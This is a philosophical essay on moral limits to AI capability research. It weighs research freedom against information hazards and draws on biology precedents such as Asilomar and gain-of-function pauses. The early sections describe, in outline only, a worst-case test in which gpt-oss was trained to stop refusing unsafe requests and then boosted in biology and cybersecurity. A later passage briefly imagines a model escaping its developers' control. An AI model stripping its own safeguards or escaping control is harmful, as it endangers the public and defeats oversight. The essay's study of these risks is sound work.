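# Whether there are defensible moral limits on AI capability research

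## What a moral limit on AI research would be

A moral limit on research is a reason strong enough to make pursuing some research wrong, whether or not it is legal. People have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) research has such limits since at least the 1970s. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that his colleagues should avoid some projects or approach them with the utmost caution. He found some obscene, such as a proposal to couple an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. Others worried him because they could have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further and proposed that people limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called "relinquishment". He argued that knowledge of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might by itself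 make mass destruction possible. In *IT Research and Development*, Weckert (2001) started from these two warnings and asked whether there is anything computer scientists ought not to find out.

The dispute now centres on capability research, and it concerns companies and governments as much as individual scientists.

### Building abilities and measuring them

Capability research includes both work that makes AI systems able to do more and work that finds out what existing systems can do. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the term in the first sense. There it covers anything aimed at making systems generally better at any sort of task, including more efficient language models and better training algorithms. With AI, the two kinds of work are harder to separate than testing a car's top speed and building a faster car, although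 testing sounds more innocent in both cases. Explaining why requires a few terms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. Most current models learn from data. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that largely determine what it produces, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or acting on the web. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

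Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, often with its safeguards removed. Testers need it because a model that refuses a task, such as helping with a cyberattack, may still be able to do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore treats elicitation as necessary for assessing certain hazards.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the model. They first trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then used the company's most effective training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its scores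 rose on many of the biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at biology. It still generally fell short of o3, an OpenAI model with unpublished weights that the company had already placed below its threshold for high risk. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a model could be by building a more dangerous version of it. They kept that version's weights private and described its training only in outline, since a full account might have instructed the attackers they were imitating. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) justifies going this far on the grounds that a rigorous assessment has to include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. That seems right, but it means that a rule allowing researchers to measure dangerous capabilities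 but not enhance them would have ruled out this test.

The same difficulty comes up in *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post named after experiments in which biologists give an organism new functions. Testing a detector for the abilities that would let a model disempower humans seems to require building some of those abilities. One commenter replied that all technological development gives matter new functions, and that the only question worth asking is how dangerous the new function is.

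### Five things a limit can restrict

"This research is off limits" can mean at least five things, and people who agree with the sentence may mean different things by it.

A moral limit can apply to a research topic, in which case the researcher must forgo the work however carefully it would be done. Lekka-Kowalik, in *Are There Things Which We Should Not Know?*, imagines a scientist who finds an equation that gives the day of a person's death, barring accident and disease. Even if the methods were blameless, once the equation became part of science, people could hardly avoid learning their own date or keep others from learning it.

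A limit on method rules out some ways of studying a topic, but not the topic itself. A ban on experiments that harm their subjects is a familiar example. In AI research, method includes how well testers isolate their computers. This became a practical worry in 2026, when tests of dangerous capabilities reached real systems.

A limit on timing delays research or makes it wait for a condition to be met. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. A company that keeps such a commitment has not given up the research, but if the condition is never met, the effect is the same as giving it up.

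Limits can also depend on who does the research. Lekka-Kowalik gives the example of contest judges, who ought not to look into the background of a competitor they are evaluating, though the audience may. A comparable limit on AI research would allow only a vetted team in a secure facility to run a hazardous test.

Finally, a limit can apply to publication, and it can be partial. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) sorts what researchers can share into eight grades, from the idea alone, through pseudocode and trained models, to a ready-made product. Each step lowers the skill needed to misuse the work. Anthropic continued its capabilities research but stated in 2023 that it generally did not publish it, because it did not want to speed up progress in the field.

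An argument for one of these restrictions often doesn't support the others. If the danger is that strangers could follow a published method, withholding the method may be enough, leaving no case for abandoning the topic. But withholding papers does little to stop thieves from copying a dangerous object, such as a set of model weights, so the case for not making the object is stronger.

### Morality, law, and who has to stop

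In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) distinguishes two kinds of independence that scientists have claimed, often together. Political independence means that the state should leave scientists wide freedom to choose their aims and methods, while moral independence means that they may choose their projects without appraising how people are likely to use the results. Robert Oppenheimer came close to claiming moral independence when he said, of his work on the atomic bomb, that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

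The claim that the state should not restrict AI research does not support the claim that such research has no moral limits. Someone can oppose all state censorship of AI research and still think that a particular researcher does wrong in publishing a particular tool, since the moral question is how to use the freedom the law leaves. A legislature may also have good reason to adopt a simple rule that prohibits some harmless projects, so a scientist whose project is prohibited need not have been planning anything wrong.

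Who is supposed to stop also matters. Douglas notes that the decision may fall to a single scientist, a journal editor, a government or, if groups can act as agents, the whole scientific community. A limit may bind only one researcher, because she has made a promise or lacks a secure laboratory. A limit that binds everyone also raises the question of who would declare it. Weckert reviews four candidates: the state, committees of experts, scientists and the public. He prefers that scientists decide, and would involve the state only in extreme circumstances, because governments can easily abuse control over science and have done so.

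### Reasons that count and reasons that settle the matter

Philosophers call a reason pro tanto if it counts for or against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. A decisive reason settles what to do once all the reasons are weighed. Suppose a laboratory could build a program that finds flaws in hospital software. The chance that criminals will use it is a pro tanto reason against building it, and the chance to repair the flaws first is a pro tanto reason in favour. There is a moral limit on building it only if the reason against is decisive. In much of the argument about AI research, one side gives a real pro tanto reason and treats it as decisive.

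Dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, illustrates the difference. Almost any useful knowledge fits that description, so being dual-use is not enough to make research impermissible. Douglas therefore defines the dual-use problem more narrowly. It arises when an agent is considering a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, that knowledge has both morally desirable and morally undesirable uses, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead. To support the last condition, which narrows the definition most, he compares scientists with the makers of household cleaning products that criminals can also turn into illicit drugs. Most people think such a manufacturer should consider the likely uses before deciding whether to sell and to whom, and Douglas sees no obvious reason to excuse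 scientists from doing the same.

Dual-use research can cause harm through objects, such as a stolen model, or through information alone. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such detail. For example, the mere idea of a nuclear fission bomb may be enough to guide a developer who is otherwise prepared. Demonstrating that something can be done may also encourage others to try, which is a problem for researchers whose work is to show what AI can do.

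An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent idea that is already public, saving an adversary the search. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents perform biological tasks relevant to biosecurity, acknowledges that its own publication poses this hazard. The paper omits the prompt for one task and judges that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweigh the remaining risk.

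Secrecy has hazards too. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He deliberately does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits. An information hazard in his sense is thus a pro tanto reason for restraint, and calling something an information hazard does not show that anyone should withhold it.

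### Two opposed defaults

When the weighing gives no clear answer, much depends on one's starting view, and Weckert describes two. The first, common among researchers, is that scientists may study any topic as long as their methods are ethical, because knowledge in itself is neither good nor bad. The second is that science should serve the wider society, which may therefore have a say in what scientists study. Society may reject a topic because it is harmful, because it is useless and a waste of public money, or because something else is more important.

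The biologist David Baltimore defended the first view in 1979. He argued that nobody can predict the consequences of research well enough to restrict it sensibly. History gives him some support, since Weizenbaum expected nothing useful from research on speech recognition, which later became an important tool for people with certain disabilities. Weckert replies that people constantly have to act on uncertain predictions, and he sees no reason to treat research differently. Baltimore also valued free inquiry because it enriches life, and he feared that repression in science would spread to other areas. Weckert agrees that this freedom is an important good, but points out that societies already restrict drunk driving and experiments on human subjects without becoming more fearful places. Baltimore admitted that his arguments weaken as research moves towards application. This is a large concession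 for AI, where researchers are often studying a working tool.

Weckert takes a position between the two views. He starts with a presumption in favour of freedom, so anyone who wants to restrict research must first make a plausible case that it will probably cause harm. The burden of proof then passes to the researchers, who should not begin or continue until they have made a good case that the work is safe.

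Requiring researchers to prove safety before doing anything further is sensible, but it suits capability testing poorly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful ability. To prove safety, researchers might need to run the experiments that the rule has stopped.

### Questions to put to each case

No default will settle a particular case, and the relevant facts for a face-reading program differ considerably from those for a code-breaking one. We can identify most of these facts by asking five questions.

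It matters who bears the risk and whether they consented to it. Hagendorff distinguishes harms to individuals from harms to whole societies. Lekka-Kowalik imagines scientists discovering an involuntary twitch that gives away a lie. Even if every participant in the study had consented, the finding would expose everyone else, including people who had refused to take part.

*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* says, in its discussion of biology, that part of a scientist's duty is to ask whether a different approach would bring similar benefits at less risk. If a safer approach would, the value of the knowledge does not justify the riskier one.

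The replaceability argument holds that abstaining from research is pointless because someone else will do it. A version of this argument was part of OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that another downloadable model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. The comparison is fair for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the previous release, a series of small additions can become a large one that nobody decided on. Baltimore argued similarly that forbidden knowledge may emerge unexpectedly from permitted research. Weckert accepts this but answers that restraint can still make the discovery less likely.

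The case for a limit depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. A developer can correct a faulty service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall model weights that strangers have downloaded. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Postponed research can usually be done later, which favours caution, but delay can also mean that a defence arrives too late to stop an attack.

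Holding back from research can prevent people from learning something, or make them learn it later or less reliably. If OpenAI had declined to build its more dangerous version of gpt-oss, it could still have counted how often the ordinary version refused unsafe requests. But it would have had to decide whether to release gpt-oss without knowing what the model could do once an attacker had trained the refusals away.

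## Whether knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake

OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss because it had to decide whether to release the model. Many defenders of free inquiry think knowledge need not be useful in this way, because knowing how things are is good in itself. They also argue, without relying on this claim, that restrictions can entrench mistakes, that people have a right to inquire, that nobody can foresee where research will lead, and that information improves decisions. Each argument supports some freedom to do research, but none shows that all research is permissible.

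### The desire to know

Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having apart from what it leads to. Aristotle begins the *Metaphysics* by saying that all people by nature desire to know. As evidence, he points out that people delight in their senses, above all sight, even when they don't plan to act on what they see. He adds that people took up sciences that serve neither pleasure nor the necessities of life only where they had leisure, as the priests who founded mathematics in Egypt did. He concludes that they must have wanted the knowledge itself, since they already had what they needed.

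Wanting something for its own sake does not make it good, since people also want revenge for its own sake. In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) names virtue, knowledge and, with some limits, pleasure as the main things that are good in themselves. He asks readers to imagine two worlds with equal virtue and pleasure, in one of which people understand nature far better. He thinks nobody can doubt that this world is better. He concludes that everyone has some duty to increase knowledge, whether their own or other people's.

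### Dust motes and stars

*Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* (Grimm, 2008) argues that many truths are not worth learning at all, such as the numbers in the telephone directory of Topeka, Kansas, or the fact that a desk has 53 motes of dust on it. If so, not all knowledge is good in itself. The philosophers Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch hold instead that every truth is worth believing at least a little, and that trivial ones seem worthless only because people nearly always have something better to do. Grimm replies that even an immortal with unlimited time would have no reason to count the dust.

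Most defenders respond by narrowing the claim to significant truths. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, thinks the objection does not justify this concession. The objection usually compares the distance between two grains of sand with the fact that stars form when clouds of hydrogen collapse. Anyone would rather learn about the stars, so inquirers must want something besides truth. But this assumes that the two sentences contain equal amounts of truth, and Treanor compares measuring truth by counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs. Knowing how stars form involves knowing many things, so someone who prefers it may simply prefer more truth to less. His point is limited because he offers no way to measure amounts of truth and does not claim that truth is all that matters.

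Philosophers still disagree about whether true belief is the only basic good of inquiry. According to *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023), critics say that those who think it is abandon their position once they rank some truths as more significant than others. Pritchard argues in *Truth as a Fundamental Value* that truth can be a fundamental value even if some truths are more valuable than others.

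Whether knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake makes little difference to limits on research, because on either view some discoveries are worth far more than others. Ross held that knowing general principles is better than knowing isolated facts, and better still the more those principles explain. Aristotle similarly considered people who have mastered medicine as an art wiser than healers who rely on experience. The healers know that a remedy helped Callias and then Socrates, while those who have mastered the art know why it helps patients of their kind. He admitted, though, that the experienced healers often cure more people.

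By these standards, much AI capability research does not rank high. One model's score on one test is close to an isolated fact, and engineers can discover that a training method works without learning why. An explanation of how training produces new abilities would be worth much more. The appeal to intrinsic value is therefore a better defence of studying AI scientifically than of building stronger models.

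Judging which questions are significant also involves the values that defenders of pure inquiry hoped to keep out. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argues this in a book that opens with the chapter *Unacceptable Images*. He imagines a chemist who studies a molecule only because its structure fascinates him, though chemists may have first noticed the molecule because an earlier generation wanted to protect workers from hazardous conditions. Kitcher concludes that no ranking of scientific questions is independent of human interests. He does not deny that some researchers are motivated by curiosity alone. But he thinks a researcher may ignore the practical uses of her work only if those uses are remote, and that she is deceiving herself if it should be obvious that other people intend to apply it. By this standard, few people who make AI systems more capable could justifiably ignore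 how their work will be used.

### How much intrinsic value can justify

Grimm compares curiosity to thirst. If I am thirsty and you are holding a cold drink, I have a reason to take it, but a stronger reason not to take what is yours. Curiosity likewise gives me a reason to find something out, but other reasons can outweigh it. Lekka-Kowalik concludes that the intrinsic value of truth does not exempt the choice of a research topic from moral judgement. She infers only that nobody can assume in advance that an inquiry is permissible, not that any topic is forbidden in itself.

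The intrinsic value of knowledge would exempt research from moral limits only if knowledge outranked every other good, and hardly anyone thinks it does. Kitcher describes the "scientific faithful", who believe that the value of knowledge usually overrides practical concerns. Even they accept that researchers may not violate the rights of their subjects. Kitcher imagines a study revealing that broccoli, bananas and bluefish, cooked in the right proportions, explode with more force than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks even the faithful might agree that scientists should not do this study. They would add that such cases are extremely rare, but that reply depends on how often research is dangerous rather than on the value of knowledge.

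Ross's ranking of goods shows the problem with always putting one good first. He ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure, and held that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) objects that a world with one more minor sin and vastly more happiness would surely be better. It recommends letting any of these goods outweigh any other in some circumstances. The objection is stronger against putting knowledge first, since discovering one more species of beetle would then justify any amount of suffering.

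The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Ross thought knowledge better than pleasure only when it partly fulfils a desire to know, because that desire is virtuous. A company that measures its model's abilities only to satisfy a regulator would therefore gain no knowledge that Ross ranked above pleasure.

Ross also treated doing good and avoiding harm as separate duties, and considered the duty to avoid harm more stringent. We may not steal from one person to give alms to another, even if the second would benefit slightly more than the first would lose. An experiment that injures outsiders therefore needs more to justify it than knowledge that slightly outweighs the injury. The principle is harder to apply when the experiment only creates a risk. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, and nobody thinks they need an extraordinary justification. Ross's list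 of duties does not specify how large a risk has to be before it counts as harming someone.

The intrinsic value of knowledge is also a stronger reason against abandoning research than against postponing it. An explanation of how neural networks learn would be about as illuminating in 2036 as in 2026, although some people who wanted to understand it would have died by then. When delay does serious harm, it is usually because someone needs the knowledge for a further purpose. Aristotle drew a related distinction when he said that all the other sciences are more necessary than the study of first causes, but that none is better.

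### Restrictions that hide their own mistakes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended free discussion without assuming that all knowledge is good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that anyone who silences a discussion assumes their own infallibility. They believe the opinion they suppress is false, but they may be wrong, and suppressing it takes away everyone else's means of finding out. Claiming that the opinion is harmful instead of false doesn't avoid the problem, because people can also be mistaken about whether an opinion is harmful.

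A restriction on research can likewise keep people from discovering an error. Suppose a government bans all research on whether AI agents can find flaws in power-grid software, because officials expect the agents to find many. If the agents would find almost none, the ban serves no purpose, but nobody can collect the evidence to show this. If they would find even more than the officials feared, the grid's operators will not learn which flaws to repair.

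Kitcher doubts that Mill's argument extends to science. He reads *On Liberty* as a defence of people's freedom to choose their own way of life, with centuries of argument about religious toleration behind it. The beliefs that matter most to Mill are those around which people organise their lives, and beliefs about an AI agent's skills are not usually among them. This seems right about Mill's main purpose. But the argument from fallibility does not depend on that purpose, since officials who base a policy on a false belief about power grids have made a mistake even if nobody lives by it.

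A more serious difficulty is that researchers are fallible too. A team that runs a hazardous experiment relies on its own opinion that the experiment is safe. Mill's remedy for error is further discussion, which works as long as the error leaves people able to correct it. If the team is wrong and a dangerous model escapes its control, later debate will not restore that control. Discussion can also fail to correct errors that are still reversible. Kitcher argues that prejudice sometimes makes the public favour one answer whatever the evidence, and that researchers therefore ought not to conduct some studies of inequality between groups.

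Human fallibility is a reason against any decision that is hard to reverse, whether it restricts research or allows it to proceed. Those who set a limit can allow for their own mistakes by giving it an expiry date, permitting a small, supervised experiment that could prove them wrong, or letting people who opposed the limit review it. Without such provisions, even a well-founded restriction may stay in force after the facts that justified it have changed.

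### Whether a right to inquire covers building

Some people regard freedom of inquiry as a right that others must respect even when restricting it would do more good. This view has some support in law. Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law guarantees freedom of research, and countries that join the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights agree to respect the freedom that scientific research requires.

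Such a right protects a researcher from interference. Like the political independence that Douglas describes, it does not show that she acts well in using it. It also does not entitle her to resources. When American physicists failed to get public money for the superconducting supercollider, a huge particle accelerator, nobody violated their freedom of inquiry.

Kitcher considers whether the right to free inquiry could at least prevent the state from protecting people whom research would harm. Its defenders would have to show that it is more fundamental than those people's rights, and he doubts that they can. He adds that respecting rights imposes burdens, which a society should distribute fairly. He concludes that there is no right to free inquiry where inquiry would unfairly add to the burdens of people who are already disadvantaged. One could instead say that the right still exists in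 such cases but is outweighed. On either account, researchers cannot simply invoke the right against outsiders whom they have exposed to danger.

How far freedom of inquiry protects AI research depends largely on whether it includes freedom to build. The case for protecting thought is very strong, because restricting it would require controlling people's minds. The case for protecting publication is nearly as strong, though Mill accepted that circumstances can weaken it. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, publishing a general article about weaknesses in hospital software differs from sending a working attack to people who are ready to use it.

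Building is a kind of action, and Mill wrote that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". A chemist's freedom to study nerve agents doesn't include making them in her flat. Training a model is like making a chemical because it produces something that can affect people who have never read about it.

Defenders of a wider right can reply that experimental science is impossible without building things. A right to study the heavens would have been of little use to Galileo if it had excluded telescopes. This is a good reason to extend the right to instruments and experiments, but not to excuse researchers from the safety rules that apply to everyone else. A factory owner may not release toxic gas over a town, and neither may a scientist who wants to learn how the gas spreads.

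AI also blurs the line between publishing and building, because someone who posts a model's weights online is publishing numbers that other people can run as a working system. It seems more sensible to judge such a release by what people can readily do with the weights than by their resemblance to a text. On that approach, a right to inquire strongly protects theory, criticism and most analysis of existing models, but gives much weaker protection to training a more capable model or removing a model's safeguards.

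### What nobody can predict

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opposed a movement in Britain that wanted the state to plan science for social ends. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle together. They do best when each watches the others and looks for the next piece to fit. If they all had to wait for one person's instructions, most of their abilities would be wasted, because that person could not foresee which pieces would fit next. Polanyi concluded that authorities can stop the advance of science but cannot steer it. He argued that the practical benefits are even harder to predict than the discoveries, because they are by-products of work on purely scientific problems.

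There is good historical evidence that research pursued for its own sake can prove useful. Defenders of such research, whom Kitcher calls the scientific faithful, point out that abstract work on computation led to the word processor and the internet, and that breeding experiments with fruit flies eventually led to medical genetics. A planner who funded only research that looked useful at the time would probably have rejected both.

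Polanyi's best-known example comes from January 1945, when he appeared on a BBC programme with the philosopher Bertrand Russell and someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation relating energy and mass. Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can predict the applications of science. But the application they missed was a weapon, so unpredictability is hardly a reason to expect research to turn out well.

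The argument from unpredictability also applies more strongly to some research than to other research. Nobody in 1905 could have traced the path from relativity to the atomic bomb, but the engineers who worked on the bomb in 1945 knew what they were making. Similarly, a mathematician studying why neural networks generalise may have no idea where her results will lead, while a team training a model to break into computer networks can predict that it will get better at doing so. Unpredictability is therefore a strong reason not to restrict the mathematician but a weak reason not to restrict the team.

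Polanyi was mainly defending a way of making decisions, in which many independent scientists choose their own problems and judge one another's results. He expected scientists to reject implausible or unimportant work, and considered their authority essential. However, his standards covered scientific merit but not danger to outsiders. His account also fits poorly with research that only a handful of companies can afford, because each company already directs its scientists centrally.

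### When more information helps a decision

The remaining argument concerns the usefulness of knowledge rather than its intrinsic value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideally rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

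The theorem concerns expected value, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an agent would choose act A if she had to decide now. If she looks at the evidence first, she can still choose A whatever it turns out to be, and this policy has the same expected value as choosing A immediately. But she can also switch to another act whenever the evidence makes that act look better. Having this option cannot lower her expected value, and it raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will lead her to a better choice. In symbols, where *e* is a possible result and *a* an act:

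Σ P(*e*) · max EV(*a* | *e*) ≥ max EV(*a*)

On the left, the agent learns the result and then picks the best act. On the right, she picks an act without learning it.

Suppose a company has a model that is dangerous with probability 0.2. Releasing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and withholding it is worth 0. Without a test, the expected value of release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the best choice is to withhold the model. A perfect, free test would let the company release the model only if it is safe. This would raise the expected value from 0 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the test is worth 8.

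But suppose that the test has a 10% chance of causing an accident, with an additional loss of 100. The expected loss from an accident is 10, which reduces the test's net value to −2, so the company should withhold the model without testing it. The test would be worth running only if the chance of an accident were below 8%, or below 0.8% if the loss were 1,000. Good's theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because the evidence is no longer free.

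The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how reliable her evidence is, and this assumption can fail too. Imagine that the test causes no accidents but misses half of all dangerous models, and that the company believes the test is perfect. The company will release the model if it is safe, and also in half the cases where it is dangerous, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −2. An ideal agent would have allowed for the test's errors and withheld the model even after it passed. This worry is realistic because it is hard to rule out a harmful ability.

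The agent must also be able to act on what she learns. If investors would force the company to release the model whatever the result, the expected value is −12 with or without the test. The proof also assumes that gathering evidence does not change the facts the decision depends on. Elicitation can change them, as it did when OpenAI built a more dangerous version of gpt-oss, which a thief could have stolen. The proof does not cover information hazards either, because it leaves out what other people do with the evidence.

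Finally, the theorem concerns one agent's values, while the risks of AI research often fall on people who have no part in the decision. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of any loss. Releasing the model untested is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the company. The risky but accurate test is worth 8 − 1 = 7, so the company will run it, although the test is worth −2 to society as a whole. But if the company would otherwise have released the model untested, the test improves society's expected outcome from −12 to −2. The case for forgoing a dangerous test is strongest when someone can stop the company from releasing the model untested.

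When a test is reliable, well contained and needs few resources, Good's theorem gives a strong reason to run it. People who forgo such a test lose something valuable, as biologists did when governments paused some of their experiments. Those who oppose a test on safety grounds should therefore be able to identify which of the theorem's assumptions fails.

### Who chooses what people study

The philosopher Deborah Johnson thinks that both sides of the debate about forbidding knowledge rely on mistaken assumptions. The traditional idea of forbidden knowledge assumes someone who already knows what the knowledge would do, as God does in the story of Eden, but human beings have to decide with only partial knowledge. The usual defence of free inquiry assumes that science is a disinterested search for truth, but people always have reasons for producing one piece of knowledge and not another. Johnson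 concludes that asking what to forbid distracts from the more important questions of who decides which knowledge science produces and how they decide. She expects that if societies paid more attention to choosing good directions for research, they would settle the question of limits in the process.

Evidence suggests that much restraint in research happens without formal prohibition. *Forbidden knowledge*, a sociological study based on interviews with 41 academic researchers, found that the processes that make some knowledge off limits are part of scientists' everyday work. Limited resources have a similar effect. Kitcher points out that because equipment, time and talent are finite, even harmless research can be unjustified if the same people could have done something much better. Every budget leaves some research undone, usually without anyone asking whether the loss of knowledge is acceptable.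 A company that assigns a thousand engineers to making its models more capable and ten to understanding them gives up a great deal of knowledge about how those models work.

Knowledge faces threats other than restrictions. The course of AI research now depends heavily on what companies expect to sell, which weakens the complaint that a moral limit would interfere with the natural course of science.

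But Johnson is too optimistic in expecting the question of limits to resolve itself. If a representative public body made all decisions about AI research and chose its priorities wisely, it might well put defending hospitals against cyberattacks first. It would then have to decide whether its researchers may test those defences by building an AI system that attacks hospitals, and choosing good priorities would not settle that question.

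## Pauses in biology research

For half a century, biologists have been deciding whether to do experiments that might endanger people outside the lab. They have abandoned single projects, paused whole classes of research and, most recently, urged one another never to build a kind of organism that does not yet exist. The outcomes are the best available evidence of the benefits and drawbacks of restraint.

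### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that when Mertz described the plan at a summer course, Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, objected at once. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so he feared that her bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz, who had not seriously considered this risk, became uneasy about genetic engineering and told Berg that she would not do the experiment.

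Other work went ahead, and in 1973 a team that included another of Berg's students put frog genes into bacteria. The result suggested that bacteria could one day make human hormones, but it increased the alarm. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The signatories included David Baltimore, who later argued against restricting research.

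The scientists who called for the pause wanted it to last only until the hazards had been better evaluated. In February 1975, an international conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety conditions, although a few experiments remained off limits. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that containment should match an experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this model in June 1976.

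Nobody had measured the risks of recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes a committee of European molecular biologists who thought in 1976 that attempts to assess those risks rested more on conjecture than on solid evidence. The committee organised an experiment with polyoma, a virus that infects mice. None of the recombinant molecules was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were significantly less infective. In January 1978 a workshop of virologists concluded that putting viral DNA into bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that December and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them.

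The original fear thus turned out to be largely mistaken. The European committee was not neutral, since its members wanted to use the technique and designed their tests partly to loosen the rules. Yet in 1980 they accepted that a very few experiments might still carry a significant hazard. But the pause was not a mistake, because Berg and his colleagues could not know in 1974 what the tests would find. Their letter asking for the pause also asked for research into the hazards, which answers Mill's worry about restrictions that hide their own errors. The general pause lasted only seven months.

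The rules that followed the pause were a greater burden than the pause itself. In late 1977 a French commission approved an experiment with virus DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory, when American scientists could do such work only under the strictest containment. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-risk facility that soon became obsolete. The NIH guidelines, much revised, are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

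Commercial competition also strained the rules. Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results after they discovered the breach, and only later destroyed them. An observer in one laboratory there wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The company Genentech built its insulin gene from synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover. In this case the restriction pushed research towards a safer method. The guidelines existed because natural fragments of animal and viral DNA might contain something unknown and dangerous, and a gene that chemists had assembled themselves avoided that problem.

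Asilomar left a good deal out, and the people who decided which dangers to consider mostly wanted to do the research themselves. At the opening session, Baltimore asked the participants not to discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses of the technique. Few of them knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on it three months earlier.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

The kind of gain-of-function research that worries people makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines.

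In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. An American advisory board first asked the journals to withhold the details, then supported publishing revised versions of both papers.

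In January 2012 flu researchers paused gain-of-function research for what they expected to be 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that a series of American policies followed. From October 2014 to December 2017 the US government withheld new funding from gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It then allowed such projects case by case, after expert review.

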